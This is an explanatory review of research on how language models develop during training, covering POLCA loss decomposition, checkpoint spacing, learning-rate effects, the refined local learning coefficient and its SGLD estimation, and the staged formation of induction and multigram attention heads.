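Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for separating several causes within one token. The method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits the change in loss by example and by direction in weight space. A direction is a particular combination of weight changes. Any training step is a sum of movements along many directions, some of which may matter for one skill but not another.

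1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, the method finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions it has already chosen. Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The researchers then discard directions along which the average loss rose over training.
2. Split the loss. For each token and direction, the method multiplies the slope of the token's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. It then adds a small correction for curvature. For example, if the slope is −3 nats per unit and the weights moved 0.01 units, the direction lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats. If another direction raised it by 0.02, the token's total loss fell by only 0.01.
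3. Add up the changes over time. This gives each token one curve per direction, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call its projected loss.
4. Cluster the curves. For each direction separately, an algorithm called HDBSCAN groups tokens with similar curves and leaves out those that fit no group. The researchers first remove tokens whose loss rose along that direction.

The method groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they need the same skill. It clusters tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several groups.

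Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on addition. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, and measured the loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. Some digits require the network to carry. In 157 + 268, for example, the ones add up to 15, so the network has to add 1 to the tens. They wanted to see whether the clusters would separate digits that need a carry from digits that don't, even though the method had no information about carrying.

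They also counted hidden breakthroughs. They located a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most sharply, and called it hidden if it came, on average for the cluster, after step 1,000, when the total loss was already flat. The table compares POLCA with simpler methods.

| What the clustering used | Highest share of carry digits in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
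| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss between checkpoints | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to individual weights (LCA, an earlier method) | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digits by position, because the network learns the thousands, hundreds, tens and ones at different speeds, but it did not find carrying. POLCA found both position and carrying. Along the first direction, one cluster contained almost only thousands digits, and along the second, one contained mostly digits that need a carry.

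The row with random directions shows that they separated the carry digits almost as well, so the benefit came mainly from splitting the loss by direction at all. But the number of hidden breakthroughs depended heavily on the choice of directions. The measure also sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. Every curve has a point where it bends most, however gently, so the 35.5% is not a count of large, sudden changes.

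The second test used ordinary text. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with about 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, they found breakthroughs only very early in training and only in one simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. POLCA started with 30 directions and kept 26. For 22 of those, the researchers could describe at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label.

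One cluster, for example, contained cases where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, there were two clusters where the loss on one tended to rise when the loss on the other fell. One contained phrases that rename a noun, as in "her brother, a doctor", and the other contained similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. An average over both clusters would partly hide these opposing changes.

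These labels are less reliable than those in the arithmetic test, where the researchers knew which digits needed a carry. The researchers refined the grammatical labels by hand after looking at typical examples, and automatic labeling can miss skills that don't fit a grammatical pattern. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have tried it only on small models.

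POLCA shows that one loss curve can contain several changes in what a network learns. It does not show which components changed, because a breakthrough along one direction in weight space could come from a single head or from weights in every head and layer.

### Too few checkpoints

If checkpoints are too far apart, separate changes can look simultaneous even when researchers track each component separately. Suppose one head forms at step 5,000 and another at step 6,500, and the researchers saved checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 8,000. They would find neither head at the first checkpoint and both at the second, just as they would if the heads had formed together or in the opposite order. If checkpoints were saved every 4,000 steps from a random starting point, two heads that formed 1,500 steps apart would fall between the same two checkpoints 62.5% of the time.

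Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined about ten checkpoints from each of three language models, looking for attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token whatever the text. In one of the models, OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints were 70,000 steps apart, which is longer than the whole training of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer network. About 160 heads became attention sinks in that time. They could all have changed within a few hundred steps, or one at a time, more than 400 steps apart.

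The OLMo models could be used to check whether one step in a training curve is many separate changes. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they have public checkpoints every 1,000 training steps.

Adding a checkpoint can split one apparent change into two. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on grammar tests rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion tokens. This may mean that the model first learned easier cases of subject-verb agreement, such as irregular plurals, and later harder ones, where another clause separates the subject from the verb.

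For some models, the public checkpoints are too far apart to answer such questions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that Apertus-8B has a checkpoint only about every 210 billion tokens. In earlier research, induction heads formed between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, and Xu found them at about 20 billion in two of the three models. If Apertus-8B is similar, its previous-token heads and induction heads would all be present at the first checkpoint, so nobody could tell which came first.

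### A change in the learning rate

Separate changes can happen at the same time because they share a cause, and frequent checkpoints would not tell them apart. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) describes a shared cause that affects the whole network. A network trains at the edge of stability when its learning rate is about the highest it can tolerate, so that a slightly higher one would make the loss explode. In runs with a peak learning rate of 0.002, the network was at this edge at eight of the nine checkpoints before a sudden cut in the learning rate. After a cut to 60%, 45% or 30% of the peak, it was not at the edge at any later checkpoint. The learning rate schedule had caused a sudden change in a property of the whole network.

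The shape of a loss curve can also depend on the learning-rate schedule. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gives a formula that predicts entire loss curves from the schedule, even when the learning rate changes abruptly. So a sudden fall in the loss right after a change in the learning rate is weak evidence that the network reorganized.

Changing the learning-rate schedule can also bring separate changes closer together. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studied a model that first learns which tokens are possible in a context and later learns which is most likely. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 384 steps delayed the first change but did not move the second by the same amount, so they occurred only about 5 million tokens apart, at 186.8 and 191.7 million. This was a single run, but it shows that the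 schedule can make two changes nearly coincide without either causing the other.

Researchers can test for a common driver by splitting one training run in two. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) resumed two copies of a run from a saved checkpoint and halved the learning rate in one. Everything else was identical, so any difference between the copies came from the learning rate. A fair comparison also has to account for the lower learning rate moving the weights less at each step. The same test would work for components. If several heads change only in the copy with the lower learning rate, lowering the rate caused the changes, directly or through another component.

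### When several measures of the output change together

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) argues for a single reorganization because several measures changed at once. Hong and Hong trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters, which they split into words. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

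The loss fell smoothly, but the generated text changed markedly between epochs 230 and 250. (An epoch is usually one pass through the training data, but the paper also calls its epochs "steps".) The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. Two statistics on how regularly correct and incorrect words occurred also changed. Hong and Hong called this a "single, coordinated restructuring event" and treated the agreement between independent measures as their main evidence.

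But the measures are not independent, because they all come from the same generated text. One of the two statistics is the index of dispersion, D, the variance of a count divided by its mean. Hong and Hong counted correct and incorrect words in 21-word blocks. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words per block then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so D is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and does the reverse for incorrect ones.

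Hong and Hong report essentially this exchange, and a growing share of correct words is enough to produce it. Their other statistic, which measures how far the counts are from a Poisson distribution, would change for the same reason. They also found brief reversals during the transition, which this calculation does not explain unless the share of correct words temporarily fell.

The timing is also less exact than the claim suggests. Hong and Hong describe the model at step 300 as still approaching the transition, and the number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400.

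The change in the generated text was reproducible across the five seeds. But Hong and Hong did not measure any component of the model, so we can infer little about its 48 attention heads. They acknowledge that the link to internal changes remains open. All 48 heads might have changed together, or most might have formed earlier, with one last head making longer words possible.

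## How is the complexity of a single head measured during training?

Wang and colleagues introduced the refined local learning coefficient (rLLC), which researchers can measure on the weights of a single attention head at every checkpoint. It applies the LLC, the complexity measure used to identify the five stages, to one component, one kind of data, or both. Researchers need such a measure to see which heads changed, because a loss curve does not show this, however finely they split it.

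### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Suppose a network has reached a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Some small changes will raise the loss by less than a threshold t, and the weights they lead to form a region around the minimum. Halving the threshold shrinks this region. The LLC, written λ, measures by how much:

λ = −lim(t→0) log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)]

V(t) is the volume of the region. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights can give the same predictions.

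In a network with a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below t when w is between −√t and √t, a stretch of length 2√t. Halving t multiplies this length by 1/√2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2t^(1/4), which shrinks by only 16% when t halves, and λ is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the length does not shrink and λ is 0. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area halves when t halves, so λ is 1.

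A network with d weights has a local learning coefficient (LLC) of d/2 if the loss rises quadratically when the weights move in any direction. For the two-layer network, which has about 3 million weights, that would be about 1.5 million. The LLC is lower if some changes to the weights leave the loss the same, and neural networks allow a great many such changes.

The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the threshold on how far their loss may be above the best loss nearby is halved. For example, if halving the threshold shrinks the region to an eighth of its volume, λ is 3, and it takes three bits to specify which eighth. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) also proves that when a network is used to encode n data points, the number of bits needed to describe the network precisely enough grows roughly as λ log n.

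The LLC depends on how a network's weights encode a function, not only on the function itself. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w that computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 when the model computes the simple function (w = 1) but only 1/16 when it computes the table (w = 0), because near zero w can change a lot with almost no effect on the output. They call the example contrived and suspect that the weights of real networks behave more like the source code of a program. Still, a high LLC directly shows only that the weights have to be set precisely.

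### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can calculate this volume directly in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the weights move at random:

λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*))

- w* stands for the weights at the checkpoint, and ℓₙ(w*) is their loss on n examples.
- w stands for randomly perturbed weights near w*, and E is the average over many of them.
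- β is the inverse temperature. Together with n, it controls how strongly the random draws favor weights with a low loss.

The probability of drawing a particular w is proportional to exp(−nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favors low loss, and the second favors weights close to the checkpoint w*. Increasing the localization strength γ keeps w closer to w*.

If the volume grows as t^λ, the share of weights whose loss is about t above the minimum is proportional to t^(λ−1). Drawing weights with the extra factor exp(−nβt) then gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), which is why the excess loss is multiplied by nβ to estimate λ. For example, if nβ is 30 and the perturbed weights have an average loss 0.2 nats higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is 6.

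The draws come from a procedure called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint's weights.
2. Pick a small random batch of data, and compute the loss and its gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight.
3. Move the weights downhill by (ε/2) × nβ times the gradient, where ε is the step size.
4. Pull them back toward the checkpoint by (ε/2) × γ times their distance from it.
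5. Add random noise with variance ε to every weight.
6. Record the loss at each step and repeat. Then average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by nβ.

Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.001, nβ to 30 and γ to 200, and ran four separate chains of 200 steps. At each step, the noise moves each weight by about 0.03, and the pull reduces its distance from the checkpoint by a tenth. A weight that has no effect on the loss therefore drifts to a typical distance of about 0.07. A weight that affects the loss stays closer, because the gradient pushes it back.

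### Restricting the measurement to one head or one kind of data

Researchers estimate a head's weight-refined LLC by letting the sampler move only that head's weights while all the others stay frozen at their checkpoint values. V(t) is then a volume in the space of that head's weights alone. The result is the number of bits needed to specify the head more precisely, given the rest of the network. The same method works for a layer or for two heads together.

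To get the data-refined LLC, Wang and colleagues keep the weights free but compute the loss on different data, such as computer code. Code often repeats variable names and syntax, so they predicted that an induction head would have a higher rLLC on code than on the training data, and that a head storing phrases that are rare in code would have a lower one. Their measurements agreed with both predictions.

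The data can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and measured how much the two-layer network's predictions differed from those of the one-layer transformer. An rLLC based on this difference covers only the patterns that a one-layer network can predict. If this rLLC falls while the head's ordinary rLLC does not, the head probably holds less information about these simple patterns and more about others.

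### Why the heads' values need not add up

The complexity of a network need not equal the sum of the complexities of its heads, as an example with only two weights, a and b, shows.

| Loss | Checkpoint | LLC of the whole | LLC of a alone | LLC of b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a = 0, b = 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (a + b)² | a = 0, b = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | a = 0, b = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
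| a²b² | a = 1, b = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the weights do separate jobs, and their LLCs add up. The second row is also an example in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). There, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The low-loss region is a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to √t, so the two weights together have an LLC of 1/2. But if b is frozen at 0, the loss is a², and a alone also has an LLC of 1/2. The same is true of b when a is frozen at 0, so the separate LLCs sum to 1, twice the LLC of the two weights together.

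In the third row, freezing b at 0 makes the loss zero for every a, so a alone has an LLC of 0. The same is true of b when a is frozen at 0. When both can move, the loss is below t only where |ab| < √t. Within the square where a and b each range from −1 to 1, that region has an area of 4√t(1 + ½ ln(1/t)). The logarithm doesn't affect the exponent of t as t approaches 0, so a and b together have an LLC of 1/2.

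A head's rLLC is not its share of the network's LLC, so subtracting the curves of individual heads from the curve of the whole network does not show which head caused a rise in the total.

The network can also change while the curve for every head stays flat. Suppose the loss is a² + b² + 2cab, and c grows from 0 to 1 during training. The loss moves from the first row of the table to the second, and the LLC of the whole falls from 1 to 1/2, while the LLC of each part stays at 1/2. Two heads that came to duplicate each other could produce this pattern.

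A head's rLLC can change even though its weights do not. In the last two rows, a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0, yet the LLC of b rises from 0 to 1/2. A previous-token head could similarly gain complexity when an induction head begins to use its output, because disturbing the previous-token head would then raise the loss. So if the curves of two heads bend at the same step, one head may depend on the other, and both need not have reorganized. Testing this would require measuring how far each head's own weights moved.

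Comparing the sum with the whole can reveal something about how the parts interact. If the loss is purely quadratic, the parts' values always sum to at least the value of the whole, as in the first two rows. A sum that falls short, as in the third row, requires a higher-order interaction. Ji and colleagues isolate the interaction between two components by perturbing them together and subtracting the loss increases from perturbing each alone. This leaves 2ab in the second row and the entire loss, a²b², in the third.

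### How reliable are the estimates?

The definition assumes a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. In the earlier example of a single weight with loss w², the true LLC is 1/2, and Wang and colleagues' values of nβ and γ give an estimate of about 0.12 at the minimum. The estimate falls to about 0 if the checkpoint is 0.1 away from the minimum and to about −12 if it is 1 away, because the sampler drifts to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. A head that further training would improve a lot could therefore look simpler than it is.

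Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that their estimates were stable throughout training if the localization was strong enough. Lau and colleagues also obtained accurate values at minima that ordinary training had found only approximately. But they warn that a very large γ can mask the effect of the loss, and recommend values between 1 and 10, far below the 200 that Wang and colleagues used. Lau and colleagues base this advice mostly on experience with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row.

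Even at a minimum, the estimate of 0.12 was well below 1/2. Ji and colleagues explain why. For a purely quadratic loss, each direction in weight space with curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction adds its full 1/2 to the estimate only if its curvature is much larger than γ/(nβ), and a direction exactly at this threshold adds 1/4. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the threshold is about 6.7. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the steep directions, and how much each direction counts depends on the settings researchers choose.

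In theory, nβ should be very large. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million examples. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the checkpoint and makes the estimate less biased, but the weights move less and the results are noisier. If nβ is too small, the sampler may move to a different minimum.

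A rough calculation suggests that the whole-network curve describes quite a wide neighborhood around each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues report that nβ was 23 for the original curve. The LLC rose by about 58 over the five stages, so the gap between the perturbed loss and the checkpoint's loss must have grown by about 2.5 nats. Training lowered the loss by about 4.5 nats in total, so the perturbations undid more than half of that improvement.

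The choice of nβ may also have moved a stage boundary. When Wang and colleagues computed the LLC of the whole network on other kinds of text, the fall during LM3 flattened out for some kinds and came earlier for others, from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They think the main cause was raising nβ from 23 to 30. If they are right, this small change shifted the start of the stage by about 1,000 steps, so a difference of that size between the curves of two heads means little unless the settings were the same.

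Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so researchers test the estimator on deep linear networks, whose LLC can be calculated exactly. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee the values they estimate for transformers, but they have reason to believe that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true LLC is higher too.

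*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five methods of estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) by sampling. It tested them on deep linear networks and checked how often the estimates put pairs of networks in the right order. A version of SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts the step size of each weight to the recent size of its gradients, did better than ordinary SGLD over a wider range of step sizes. Ordinary SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, where the widest range of weight changes leaves the loss unchanged. Two heads that differ in degeneracy will therefore have different errors, which could put their estimates in the wrong order.

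They also estimated the rLLC of a single attention head during the training of a four-layer transformer. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, but ordinary SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while ordinary SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. No theorem guarantees that either method will converge in such networks. The usual proofs require that the gradient not grow too quickly away from the minimum, a condition that fails even for a two-layer linear network.

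Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not get far enough from the checkpoint in the time available, and the complexity estimate is too low. Too large a step makes the estimate too high or causes the calculation to break down. They recommend checking that the recorded loss has stopped rising before averaging it, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

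### Comparison with curvature and ablation

The Hessian trace, the total curvature of the loss over all weights, is an older measure of how tightly the data constrain the weights. The traces of the parts always sum to the trace of the whole, but the trace does not show whether two weights do separate jobs or the same one. The losses a² + b² and (a + b)², for example, both have a trace of 4. For the loss a²b², the trace at the origin is 0 because the loss has no curvature there.

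The trace also depends on units. Measuring w in units ten times as large turns a loss of w² into 100w² and raises the trace from 2 to 200, while the true LLC stays at 1/2. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC does not change under any smooth, reversible change of variables. The estimate is not fully invariant, because the localization term depends on the units of the weights. With the settings above, the estimate would rise from 0.12 to 0.48.

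Wang and colleagues measured the Hessian trace of their two-layer network throughout training. The whole-network trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It kept rising during LM5, when the LLC had almost stopped rising. The traces of individual heads distinguished some head types, such as previous-token heads, but the curves were noisy, and it was often unclear whether a bump was a real turning point. The results on code were inconclusive. A practical advantage of the trace is that its settings hardly matter.

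They regard the partial agreement as meaningful because the two methods use different information and so are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses losses and gradients at many nearby points. The methods are unlikely to share errors, but the quantities they measure overlap. When all the curvatures are well below the threshold γ/(nβ), the formula for the LLC estimate in the quadratic case reduces to a multiple of the trace, so the two would agree for that reason alone.

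In an ablation, researchers replace a head's output and measure how much the loss rises. Wang and colleagues replaced it with zero, the head's average output, or its output on a different, randomly chosen text. The final ranking of the heads under the third method was very close to the ranking by rLLC. Ablation was better at showing that head 0:0 behaved unusually early in training, and the rLLC was better at distinguishing induction head 1:6 from the heads that store common phrases.

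Ablation and the rLLC can also disagree because ablation measures what a head contributes now, whereas the rLLC measures how precisely its weights must keep their current values. Suppose the loss is (a + b − 1)² and the checkpoint has a = 1 and b = 0. Setting b to zero changes nothing, so ablation gives b a score of 0. But with a frozen at 1, the loss is b², so b has an LLC of 1/2. Similarly, a head that does nothing useful can have a positive rLLC because changing its weights would interfere with other heads.

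### Does the method work on larger models?

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They had no true values to compare the estimates with, so they compared them with how far each model could be compressed. A network whose weights need little precision should be storable in fewer bits before its loss rises by a fixed amount. As expected, models with a higher LLC were harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear for much of training. This supports using whole-network estimates at that scale, but it does not test estimates for single heads.

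Ji and colleagues did test components, and their results are more mixed. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons, at all 154 public checkpoints. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in nested sequences, for which the correct procedure is known. They first used interventions alone to find the components involved, then compared these with the shape of the loss around each component.

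They found that the standard sampler does not work well at this scale. With the usual localization, it moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. With a localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflects only the pull toward the checkpoint, not the loss. They therefore limited the draws for each component to a region where the model's predictions stay the same, and separately calculated how much of each estimate came from curvature.

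Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its effect on the task, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Many components can therefore seem to develop together because their curves share the same general rise, so one should subtract the shared trend before looking for turning points in individual heads. The number of steep directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the continued growth of a bracket-matching component that had already formed.

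Ji and colleagues also found that the interaction between two components, measured from the shape of the loss, tracked the interaction between the effects of removing them. So the interaction terms, which keep the parts from summing to the whole, can be measured in a model with a billion weights, and they correspond to components that work together.

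## Do attention heads change together within a stage?

Wang and colleagues measured the refined local learning coefficient (rLLC) of all 16 attention heads in the two-layer network over its 50,000 training steps. The heads' rLLC curves are similar at first, then separate into a few groups. Curves in the same group rise and fall at similar times, but those in different groups often do so at different times within the same stage.

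### Sorting the heads by what they do

The groups matter only if the heads in each group also do similar work. To find out what each head does without using the rLLC, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then checked whether each token fitted one of four patterns, in this order:

1. Induction: the token continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.
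2. Bracket matching: the token closes something that the text opened earlier. This includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither ... nor".
3. Skip n-grams: the token completes a common phrase with a gap in it, such as "prevent ... from".
4. N-grams: the token completes a common phrase without a gap.

This, together with scores for where each head attends, gave four types of head. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Head 0:5 is a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to the token at its own position. The other eleven are multigram heads, which mainly store common token sequences, with or without gaps.

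The multigram heads differ from one another. Bracket matching explains 98% of the tokens that depend most on head 1:5, while head 1:0 is important for prices and hyphenated phrases, and head 1:4 for phrases common in news articles. Multigram heads that store more sequences tend to have a higher rLLC at the end of training.

### Do the curves recover the types?

Wang and colleagues then ran four clustering algorithms on the curves. The best known, K-means, treats each curve as a point with one coordinate per checkpoint and sorts the points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. They described each head by two curves joined end to end, its rLLC on the training text and its rLLC on computer code.

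The algorithms gave very similar groupings for layer 1. With two groups, they separated the induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups, they also split the multigram heads into three pairs. One pair was 1:3 and 1:5, the two heads in that layer that specialize in bracket matching. The other pairs, 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, did not correspond to any obvious difference in the text patterns.

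The match is rougher in layer 0. With two groups, multigram head 0:0 was in the same group as the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head split off, depending on the algorithm. The odd grouping of 0:0 may be due to its earlier behavior. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, which it had largely stopped doing by the end of training.

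The groupings are tentative because each layer has only eight curves and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the plots. They chose three or four groups for layer 0 and two or four for layer 1. Standard scores for judging a clustering did not help, which they attribute to the small number of curves and to the scores measuring distance when the shape of a curve seems to matter more.

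An algorithm that split off two of the eight heads in layer 1 at random would pick the two induction heads one time in 28. So the result for layer 1 is unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is far from overwhelming. The agreement between the four algorithms adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all used the same curves. Those included the curves for code, where induction heads have an unusually high rLLC, which probably made the induction heads easier to separate.

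A better test is whether the groups carry over to new networks. Wang and colleagues trained three more networks with different random seeds and sorted the heads in each using the groups from the original run. Most heads of each type were assigned to the right group. The exceptions they name are in layer 0, where the method did not distinguish a previous-token head from the current-token head in one run and did not single out the current-token head in another.

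Heads of the same type develop similarly, but their curves could be similar because of coincidence, a common cause, or one head depending on another. The order in which the heads change and the connections between them are better evidence of which explanation is right.

### Two induction heads, thousands of steps apart

At the end of training, induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 have almost the same rLLC on the training text, but 1:6 has a much higher rLLC on code. Wang and colleagues looked at the predictions that worsened most when they removed each head. Those that depended on 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters, so the two heads seem to handle different kinds of text.

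Heads 1:6 and 1:7 also formed at different times. On code, the rLLC of 1:7 rose and peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. Stage LM4, in which the induction heads form, lasts 8,500 steps, so this delay is a considerable part of it.

To check the timing independently, Wang and colleagues used the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. If the network's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A lower score means that the preceding text improves the network's predictions more.

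They computed this score with one induction head's output replaced by its average, so that any induction had to come from the other head. With 1:7 replaced, the score fell when the code rLLC of 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 replaced, it fell when the code rLLC of 1:7 peaked. Each head therefore began to contribute to induction at about the time its own code rLLC peaked.

Wang and colleagues then measured the rLLC of both heads together by letting the weights of both vary at once. This joint curve has one peak, which came when the in-context learning score of the intact network stopped falling and marks the completion of the ability the heads share. Measuring the heads separately gives two peaks, so a researcher who tracked only the pair, or only the score, could easily conclude that the induction heads formed in one step.

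The delay does not show that the heads developed independently, because 1:7 might slow down 1:6. Once 1:7 can continue repeated sequences, the network has less to gain from a second head that does the same. Or 1:6 might form later because the patterns it handles are rarer in the training text. Observing normal training is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The second induction head is also optional. Two of the four networks developed two induction heads, and the other two developed only one.

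| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

In all four runs, the number of previous-token heads equals the number of induction heads. One might expect this if each induction head tended to develop together with a previous-token head, but four runs are too few to establish that. Two of the runs have a second head of each type, and even if the numbers were unrelated, the second heads would appear in the same two runs one time in six.

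### The multigram circuit

The induction circuit was already known when Wang and colleagues began their study. Their rLLC curves led them to a second circuit, which connects the multigram heads in the two layers.

Until about LM3, the two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer network. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the layers later began to work together on more complex sequences, the heads might have to drop some of the simple ones they had stored. They tested this with a version of the rLLC that covers only what a one-layer network can predict. During LM3, this rLLC began to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 and rose for the heads in layer 1. In LM5 it fell in layer 1 too, but much less.

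A fall was easy to explain for some heads, such as the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, which first stored simple sequences and later served other functions. It was more surprising for the multigram heads in layer 0, because removing them mainly harmed the prediction of common sequences throughout training.

At step 8,500, head 0:7 was important for completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By step 50,000, these were no longer among the tokens most affected by removing the head, and many of the most affected tokens involved closing brackets. Head 1:1 had also taken over predicting "than" after "more", which head 0:7 did earlier in training.

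The phrase "years ago" moved between heads in a similar way. At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases like this one, and head 1:0 did not appear to contribute. By step 50,000, head 1:0 predicted "ago" in these phrases, while 0:0 predicted it only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago".

Transfers like this are hard to explain as coincidence, because one head gains what another loses. But the comparison uses only two checkpoints, more than 40,000 steps apart, so it can't show which head changed first. Head 1:0 might have learned the phrase and made 0:0 redundant, or 0:0 might have lost it and left an error that 1:0 learned to correct.

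#### The path-patching test

Wang and colleagues suspected that the layer 0 multigram heads had begun to supply information to those in layer 1. They tested this on made-up sentences with parentheses, using head 1:5, the bracket matcher. Replacing the output of 1:5 with its average raised the loss sharply, so the network clearly uses this head to close brackets. They then used a technique called path patching to find out whether 1:5 relies on the layer 0 multigram heads:

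1. Run the network with the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save what head 1:5 produces.
2. Run the intact network on the same text, but insert the saved output of 1:5.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact network.

In the second run, every part of the network except 1:5 receives the normal outputs of the layer 0 heads. Any rise in the loss must therefore come from giving 1:5 their average outputs instead.

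On nested brackets, where one pair sits inside another, the loss rose at about the time the rLLC curves had suggested a change of role. Non-nested pairs did not require the cooperation. On these pairs, the same intervention made predictions worse during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5.

This is good evidence of a working connection, because the rLLC curves suggested when it should appear and a different method found it. But the evidence covers only one of the six multigram heads in layer 1 and one kind of pattern. It shows that 1:5 uses the layer 0 heads once it has formed, but not whether 1:5 could have formed without them.

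#### Composition scores

The K-composition score, which Elhage and colleagues defined, measures how closely a later head's weights match an earlier head's. A head compares its own position with earlier ones to decide where to attend, and K-composition concerns what it reads at those earlier positions. The score is

‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream, M is the matrix through which the later head reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes, and it cannot exceed 1. Two unrelated random matrices would score about 1/16 in this network because its residual stream has 256 dimensions.

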